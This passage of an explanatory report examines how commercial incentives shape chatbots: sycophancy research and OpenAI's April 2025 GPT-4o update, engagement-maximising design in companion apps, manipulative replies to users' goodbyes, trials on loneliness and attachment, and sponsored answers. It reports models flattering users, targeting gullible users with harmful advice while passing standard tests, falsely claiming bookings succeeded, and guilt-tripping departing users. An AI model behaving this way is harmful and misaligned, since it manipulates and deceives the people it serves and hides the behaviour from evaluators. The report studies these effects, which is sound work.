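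The researchers then had only some of the therapy users reward bad advice. These users' background information hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were just 2 percent of users, the trained model encouraged harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else ordinary advice. This earned the most reward because the other users rated sound advice higher.

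Such a model would be hard to catch, because the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but that model then discouraged users from booking.

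The researchers used simulated users, not real people, and designed them to reward bad behavior. They acknowledge that such feedback is unrepresentative in some settings but argue that it is plausible for a minority of users. The experiment is therefore evidence about what training does when such users exist, but not about how many there are.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Evidence from a real product came five months later. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it regularly. In the spring of 2025, its engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in live tests, users preferred the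 answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial at the time. Before that, the priority had been for researchers to produce impressive demonstrations of cutting-edge AI.

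HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. According to OpenAI, some testers felt the model was slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges earlier internal discussions of the risk, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as flagging it.

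OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh its testers' impressions against good test scores and the favorable response from users. It released the update and later called that decision wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One person jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including answers that validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

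OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published while users were still complaining, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a second, more specific account on May 2. The update had combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This resembles the second case in the example above, where flattery wins because quality counts for less.

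Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This can be true and the data can still be risky, because users can only mark down the faults they notice, and they seldom notice excessive praise.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its behavior as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

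OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when live tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which was less validating and did more to challenge delusional ideas.

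The episode is good evidence for the argument's second premise, that a developer can increase use by changing the model. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the worst version was available for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but at least one of them had begun those conversations before the April update. Ads in ChatGPT were still months away, and a later section considers whether its funding played any part.

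OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it did not report that the update had singled out susceptible people, as the model in the 2024 experiment did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages, for example by calling an idea the basis of a multibillion-dollar business. This rate is alarming, but the logs came only from people caught up in delusional spirals, so they can't show whether the chatbots treated these people differently from anyone else.

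### What flattery does to people's judgment

The best-known experiments on sycophancy's effects are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers began by comparing 11 models with people, and found that the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average. The models were those available in mid-2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.

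The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit community had blamed the person who asked for advice, then read an answer that either took that person's side or blamed them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how ratings from participants who got sycophantic answers differed from the others' ratings, in points on a seven-point scale.

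| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the answer | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, with advice labeled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

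In the live chat, sycophancy made people about 25 percent more confident that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to make amends. It also raised their trust in the model by 8 or 9 percent, depending on the kind of trust, and their stated likelihood of using it again by 13 percent. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

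Warning labels may not help much. Participants who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person wrote it, but the flattery affected both groups' judgment equally. Many people described the sycophantic model as objective or honest. Users who think praise is a fair assessment have no reason to discount it or click thumbs-down.

In the live experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to the preprint of the same paper. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from flattery making them overconfident. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, so feeling less sure of being right was not necessarily an improvement. The team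 had considered a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that flattery may do less damage in one conversation than the *Science* figures imply, although Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes.

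Repeated use had other effects. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot came to feel nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They also became less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers had classed this satisfaction measure as exploratory. People with the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with others. An effect on satisfaction this small would matter little to most individuals, but it could add up across hundreds of millions of users if it lasted.

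The evidence on practical tasks is mixed. Naveed and Fain mention an experiment in which sycophantic help kept people from correcting their misconceptions about a technical problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with a chatbot, some participants protected themselves by always asking it for other ideas or for the drawbacks of their own ideas, while others trusted it by default.

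Naveed and Fain's own studies found little harm. They had 200 people discuss policy questions and 198 people revise emails, each with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. Which version people used didn't significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. But with only about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

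Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they liked the two sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one. Once a model is as agreeable as GPT-5.4-mini, more flattery may therefore gain its developer little approval, and the commercial risk lies in making the model less agreeable.

### How common sycophancy is now

When Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on a benchmark of contested opinions. When instructed to put accuracy first, it agreed 54.8 percent of the time. They also gave the model factual questions and then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. Afterward, 59.6 percent of the ordinary version's answers were correct, compared with 81.9 percent for the version told to put accuracy first and 8.7 percent for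 the most sycophantic version. Developers can evidently change a model's sycophancy a great deal through its instructions alone.

These tests deliberately pressure a model. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, starting with a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. After limiting the sample to one conversation per user, the researchers found about 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their personal life. An automatic classifier judged the answers by the criteria described earlier, such as whether Claude pushed back and whether its praise was proportionate.

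Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations about guidance. The rate was 38 percent for spirituality and 25 percent for relationships. Relationships came up in 12 percent of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of the sycophantic conversations about relationships, Claude agreed that the user's partner was at fault after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

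Pressure from users contributed to Claude's sycophancy. The rate was 18 percent when people pushed back against its answers and 9 percent when they didn't. People pushed back most often about relationships.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training conversations about relationships. For each one, the model produced two answers, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, without considering users' approval. To test the result, the researchers had newer models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement.

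For this test, the researchers used conversations in which people had clicked Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with the company. Feedback from these buttons can train a model to flatter, but the shared conversations can also provide examples of flattery to correct.

Anthropic was assessing its own product with a Claude model as the classifier, and staff checked only a small number of the model's judgments. The 9 percent also can't be compared with the 51 percent that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts, because they chose disputes in which the person asking was in the wrong. Many people who ask Claude for guidance have presumably done nothing that calls for criticism.

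### Whether flattery loses users in the end

A developer that wants lasting customers might have good reason to avoid flattery. If people learn that a chatbot praises everything, its praise becomes useless to them, and bad advice may eventually harm them enough that they leave. In that case, the developer's interests and the user's would coincide in the long run.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9 percent of them. Some people no longer knew which of ChatGPT's answers to believe. Others lost motivation when they realized that their confidence in their work rested on flattery. But some valued the validation as emotional support.

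A short live test could miss this kind of disappointment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of a candid chatbot's subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for 20 months. Subscribers use a flattering version 5 percent more per month, but 5.5 percent of them cancel each month, so the average stay drops to about 18 months. Total use per subscriber over the whole stay falls by about 5 percent. In a two-week test with 10,000 people on each version, about 250 would cancel the candid version and 275 the flattering one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company would see the extra use and might never connect the cancellations to the flattery.

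There is no direct evidence that real cancellations follow this pattern, and the evidence on repeated use mostly points the other way. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly well understood by the sycophantic chatbot and showed no sign of tiring of it. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A substantial minority therefore preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot, and a developer could lose such users by offering only one personality.

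GPT-4o also kept some devoted users. When OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Some of them protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. These daily users are too few to show what most people want, but they stayed loyal to the model for many months after it was publicly ridiculed.

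OpenAI seems to have returned to seeking users' approval because of its usage figures. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) explain in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that these signals include one-click feedback from users, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They report that using this data had significantly increased the number of daily users, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of using it.

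Some of that increase in daily users may have come from better answers, since users' clicks also penalize mistakes and unhelpful replies. The total doesn't show how much came from better answers and how much from flattery. A company with a year-end target also has little reason to wait and see whether its new users are still there a year later.

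## Compulsive use: when a chatbot is built to hold people

Flattery can bring people back to a chatbot, but a developer can also aim directly for longer conversations and more frequent visits. Some of the resulting use may be compulsive, but most studies use easier measures, such as minutes spent, messages sent or how attached people say they feel.

### A company that selected replies for longer chats

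Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, the company's researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) gave an unusually frank account of how to make these chats last. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often, so they used those behaviors to measure its quality.

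Chai's chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message. A second, smaller model scored them, and the user saw only the reply with the highest score. The researchers left the chatbot unchanged and trained the scoring model on records of what earlier users had done after each reply. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one, and a third predicted both.

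The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table compares these groups with one whose chatbot had no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

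These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have come back on day 30, a 30 percent increase means 13 did. In other tests, conversations became up to 70 percent longer.

Chai's results support the argument's second premise, that a developer can raise use by changing the product. They also show that choosing replies people accepted did more to bring them back than choosing replies that kept them talking. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session, but Chai didn't report whether its users were better off.

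Chai also accepted higher computing costs to make chats longer. Generating four replies takes about four times as much computing as generating one. Generating 16 lengthened conversations further, but Chai stayed with four because of the cost and the delay. Each added second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3 percent.

### Features that prolong or restart use

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) describes what a new user encountered in November 2025 in five popular companion apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. Much of it would be familiar to users of game-like trading apps. The table draws mainly on the paper's examples.

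| Feature | Example in a chatbot | Closest trading-app feature |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | An answer ends by suggesting something else to discuss | Lists of top movers, which suggest a next trade |
| Unprompted messages | Linky's characters write to the user first | Push notifications |
| Streaks and daily rewards | Replika, Linky and Paradot give in-app currency for the first visit of the day | Points for trading |
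| Levels | Using Linky, Paradot or Replika raises a relationship level, which unlocks features | Achievement badges |
| Leaderboards | Linky ranks users by how much they use its features | Leaderboards of returns |
| Prize draws | Linky users spend in-app currency on random cards | Prize draws for buying |
| Memory | A character refers to earlier conversations | None |
| Romantic personas | Paradot offers dating scenarios | None |
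| Appeals not to leave | Nomi's character begs a departing user to stay | None |

The trading-app trials are a reasonable guide to how rewards and notifications affect chatbot use, since points and alerts made people trade more. The leaderboards are less comparable. The Ontario leaderboard, which ranked people by their returns, reduced trading, whereas Linky's leaderboard rewards people for using the app.

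Follow-up questions are common in general assistants as well as companion apps. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) classifies excessive ones as "interaction padding", a design that prolongs use for the developer's benefit. But good tutors and doctors also ask questions, so counting them can't distinguish padding from help. Follow-up questions may matter most for "epistemic rabbit holes", a pattern that *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) lists alongside escapist role-play and attachment to a companion. This pattern can develop with an ordinary assistant that has no romantic persona.

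The three features without a trading counterpart work only if the user treats the chatbot somewhat like a person. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations among people already experiencing delusions. Romance may have kept them talking, or people already inclined to talk longer may have been more likely to bring up romance.

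Rauh and colleagues audited the features of companion apps but recorded only the first days of use. They sometimes disagreed about when a way of attracting users becomes manipulative. They did not test how the features affect users, so other studies have to establish that.

### When users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to an AI companion before closing the app, which gives the app a chance to respond. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in about 12 to 23 percent of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

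They then tested six apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's last reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai, an average of 37.4 percent across the five. It was zero for the sixth app, Flourish, which offers a wellness companion and is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose besides profit.

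Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something interesting still to come. Others implied that the user was abandoning the character, and a few described the character physically holding the user back. The audit doesn't prove that anyone designed these replies. Many of the characters are fictional, and a model that has learned from novels may play a clinging lover without special instructions. Chai, which two years earlier had openly selected replies to make chats longer, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five. But a developer can find these replies as easily as the researchers did and train the model to avoid them.

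To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person a randomly assigned reply. After a polite reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies kept people for 26 to 47 seconds longer than the polite one.

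People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint of one more thing made them curious, while the other replies worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving, and a usage log would count those messages as engagement.

Manipulative replies to goodbyes probably have little effect on total use. Suppose people say goodbye in 23 percent of conversations, 37 percent of the replies are manipulative, and each works as well as the most effective one in the experiment. The average conversation would then be about 7 seconds longer. In a further experiment, manipulative replies made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. Some of these replies may therefore reduce total use.

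### Separating the product from its users

As with trading apps, there may be a selection effect, since a lonely person may seek long conversations with any chatbot available. Studies that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot avoid this problem.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations from OpenAI's own data, and surveyed 4,076 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. Voice may draw out people's feelings, or people who want to talk about their feelings may choose voice.

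OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a randomized trial, which points toward the second explanation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who used text. These advantages faded among the heaviest users.

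The version affected how long people used the chatbot each day, from 4.4 minutes with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Some of the gap between text and voice may exist only because speaking takes longer than reading. The difference between the two voices suggests that expressiveness can add a little time, but people who got the engaging voice were not more dependent.

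In the trial's best-known result, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But because participants chose how long to talk, with averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes a day, this result may reflect what kind of people talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made participants lonelier overall.

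Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, came closer to isolating the effect of a chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they altered the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version and had them talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

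After the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a warmer version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also became about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to these results, which is surprising given how heavily companion apps advertise memory.

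About 23 percent of participants liked the chatbot less over the weeks but felt sadder about parting from it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency. The warmer versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, which implies rates of roughly 25 percent for warmer versions and 21 percent for colder ones. Most people who fitted the pattern would therefore probably have done so with a colder chatbot too, and some probably fitted it only because their ratings fluctuated by chance. When people used a warmer version and discussed personal matters instead of politics, there was one extra case for every 11.

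People were most attached to a moderately warm version of the chatbot, because they found the warmest one off-putting. The median model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's default personality to that level of warmth. But the trial fixed when people talked to the chatbot, so it couldn't show whether they would have used it more than they meant to.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend 10 minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial, they asked 65 people from each group whether they had continued. Fourteen had used Replika again and 6 were still using it, while 40 had played the word games again and 26 were still playing. An ordinary person who tries a companion app is evidently not very likely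 to get hooked. But a trial this small could easily miss a problem that affects one user in a hundred, and people who seek out Replika may differ from people researchers pay to try it.

Studies of people who already use companions have the opposite weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. The researchers adjusted for the high dropout rate, but that doesn't rule out other causes, such as a divorce or an illness, which could both lower someone's well-being and lead them to a chatbot. Nearly a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots.

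*do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), a page from the maker of a wellness app, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later use. This pattern is consistent with a vicious circle, but without random assignment the study can't rule out other causes.

It is also hard to predict who will have trouble. In the one-year follow-up by Suh and colleagues, age was the only personal characteristic that reliably predicted problematic use. Loneliness and impulsiveness at the start did not, but the study was small and could have missed all but fairly strong links. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that research had not yet shown that people's bonds with chatbots amount to true psychological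 attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

The randomized trials give good evidence that a chatbot's design can somewhat increase users' attachment and the time they spend with it, but they don't show that it makes ordinary users compulsive. Some people clearly do lose control of their use, and it is uncertain how many of them would have done so with a product that did less to keep them engaged.

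### How companion apps earn money

Companion apps sell subscriptions and in-app purchases, and some carry ads. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* gives estimates from Appfigures, a firm that tracks app sales. By July 2025, people had downloaded these apps 220 million times and spent $221 million in them, or about $1 per download. Most users presumably pay nothing, so the revenue depends on a committed minority. The top tenth of the apps earned 89 percent of that revenue.

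Attachment can be worth a lot even to an app without ads. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month and 10 percent of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for 10 months and pays $100. If attachment to a character cuts cancellations to 8 percent, the average subscriber pays $125, even if they send no more messages. Since messages cost money to answer, the most profitable subscriber may be someone who talks for five minutes every night and is too attached to cancel.

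In-app purchases come closer to tying revenue to usage. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined have their own currencies, which people can spend on gifts for a character or on more and better images. These currencies make it harder for people to track how much real money they spend, and a leftover balance gives them a reason to come back. Linky puts its daily reward on the subscription page, so people see the subscription offer each time they collect the reward.

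Some apps use the user's relationship with a companion to make sales. Replika displays the user's companion behind its subscription offers, and the companion responds warmly to purchases. Paradot tells users that their character has formed memories of them, then asks them to upgrade when they try to view those memories. When researchers told the characters that they would cancel and delete the apps, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked for an explanation.

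Apps without ads also give manipulative replies when users say goodbye. Replika and Character.ai carried no ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, yet they gave such replies to more than a quarter of farewells. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai did carry ads. All five apps sold paid extras, while Flourish did not. This is consistent with paid extras creating the incentive, but Flourish also differs in its purpose and legal form, and one app is too few to tell which of these differences matters.

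### Relief from loneliness, and people who value heavy use

AI companions can make people feel better, at least for a while. In an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who had just talked to one had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 in a control group.

It is less clear that the relief lasts. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness over three weeks in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month and had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial with nearly 300 first-semester university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive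 AI companion did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. But someone willing to text isn't always available, and the students were presumably less isolated than many people who turn to AI companions.

Some heavy chatbot users are satisfied. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study in which a group of "satisfied dependents" reported less loneliness than other users but more problematic use. Some of them might endorse their heavy use on reflection. But a problematic-use score can also reflect lost sleep or neglected work, and feeling less lonely doesn't undo those harms.

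Grief over a changed companion is similarly ambiguous. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update alters their companion's personality. People grieve for things they value, so this doesn't show that the relationship was bad for them, but it does show how much power the developer has over them. The developer can change or withdraw the companion at any time, or charge users more to keep it.

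### Breaks, age limits and less clinging models

In August 2025, OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, in the same post that explained what it optimizes ChatGPT for. That October, Character.AI said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. There is little public evidence on whether either measure reduces compulsive use. Users can dismiss a reminder with a tap, and an age limit depends on how well the company can tell users' ages. Age limits could affect many users, since 52 percent of the 1,060 US teenagers in a survey cited by Rauh and colleagues regularly used AI companions, broadly defined.

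There is better evidence on much longer breaks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some said they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT.

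Most of these participants used AI mainly to get things done, so their use was probably not compulsive. An assistant may therefore reduce people's contact with others by being useful, even without features designed to hold them. The trial also provides little evidence about break reminders, since a pause of a few minutes wouldn't lead many people to ask a colleague for help.

Changing the chatbot's personality might help more than interrupting the user. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the colder versions more engaging as the month went on, which is partly why the warmer versions lost most of their lead. A developer that compares versions after a single conversation will therefore overestimate how much users want a chatbot that seeks a relationship. Chai's experiment also suggests that an app can get users to return without trying to make each conversation longer. A developer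 may therefore lose less by making its chatbot less clingy than a short test would suggest, though a companion app that depends on attachment would still lose more than a general assistant.

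## Persuasion: whether sponsors change what the model says

An advertiser gains little from a long conversation unless it leads to a sale. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a security expert and a data scientist ask whether an AI agent helping someone plan a vacation recommends an airline because the flight suits the traveler or because the airline pays for every mention. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Researchers have designed systems in which ads would influence the answers, and have tested what models do when told to favor a sponsor.

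### How far a sponsor can reach into an answer

| Arrangement | What the sponsor's money affects | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled ad beside the answer | The space next to the answer, whatever the conversation is about | Ordinary banner ads |
| Ad chosen from the conversation | Which ad appears, but not the answer | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's AI Overviews |
| Sponsored passage inside the answer | Part of the text | Research designs |
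| Model trained or adjusted to favor a brand | Potentially every sentence | Research designs and experiments |

The large assistants that carry ads choose them based on the conversation. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed companies' official documents as of May 2026. Copilot, for example, uses the whole session to pick an ad, then shows it below the answer and explains how it relates to the conversation. In some markets, Google can also place ads within an AI Overview, which comes close to a sponsored passage. Qiu and Mei found no documented product that auctions part of the answer's text. Elon Musk's 2025 plan to put ads in Grok's answers could have led to one, but they found no official description of an ad product in Grok. The review can't rule out secret steering, because a company doing it would be unlikely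 to disclose it.

An adjusted model is the hardest case to detect because it may produce nothing that anyone could label as an ad. It can favor a brand just by describing the rivals without enthusiasm. Qiu and Mei therefore define commercial influence by comparing two probabilities:

influence = P(the model recommends the product, with the sponsor's intervention) − P(the model recommends it, without the intervention)

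Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel to 30 of 100 travelers when nobody pays, and to 50 when the hotel pays. The sponsor's influence is 20 percentage points. Each traveler sees only one answer, so none of them can measure that influence.

### Putting ads into a finished answer

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose a way to sell space inside an answer without letting sponsors influence the rest of it. The model first writes an answer with no ads, and the gaps between passages become possible ad slots. Advertisers write their ads in advance and bid on broad categories, such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the user's question. At each gap, the system estimates how likely the reader is to have each category in mind. It multiplies each of an advertiser's bids by the probability for that category and adds up the results.

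Suppose an answer about visiting New York has just covered how to get there, and the system gives airlines a probability of 70 percent and hotels 20 percent. An airline's bid of 10 cents is then worth 7 cents for that slot, and a hotel chain's bid of 20 cents is worth 4 cents. The airline wins and pays 4 cents, the value the hotel chain lost by not getting the slot. After a paragraph about where to stay, the hotel chain would probably win. The platform can screen the ads beforehand and label them, and it inserts them without changing a word.

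The auction is designed to maximize the combined gains of the advertisers and the platform. The user's gain counts only indirectly, because the ads have to fit the surrounding text and the model writes its answer before any ad is chosen. If two airlines' ads fit the paragraph equally well, the higher bidder wins even if its flights are worse value. Search ads have the same weakness, but the reader at least has an unsponsored answer to compare with the ad.

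People may dislike even this arrangement. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, and 65 percent called ads in AI answers unacceptable, while 4 percent called them acceptable. The sample is small, and few respondents had probably had much experience with such ads.

### Training the model on advertisers' bids

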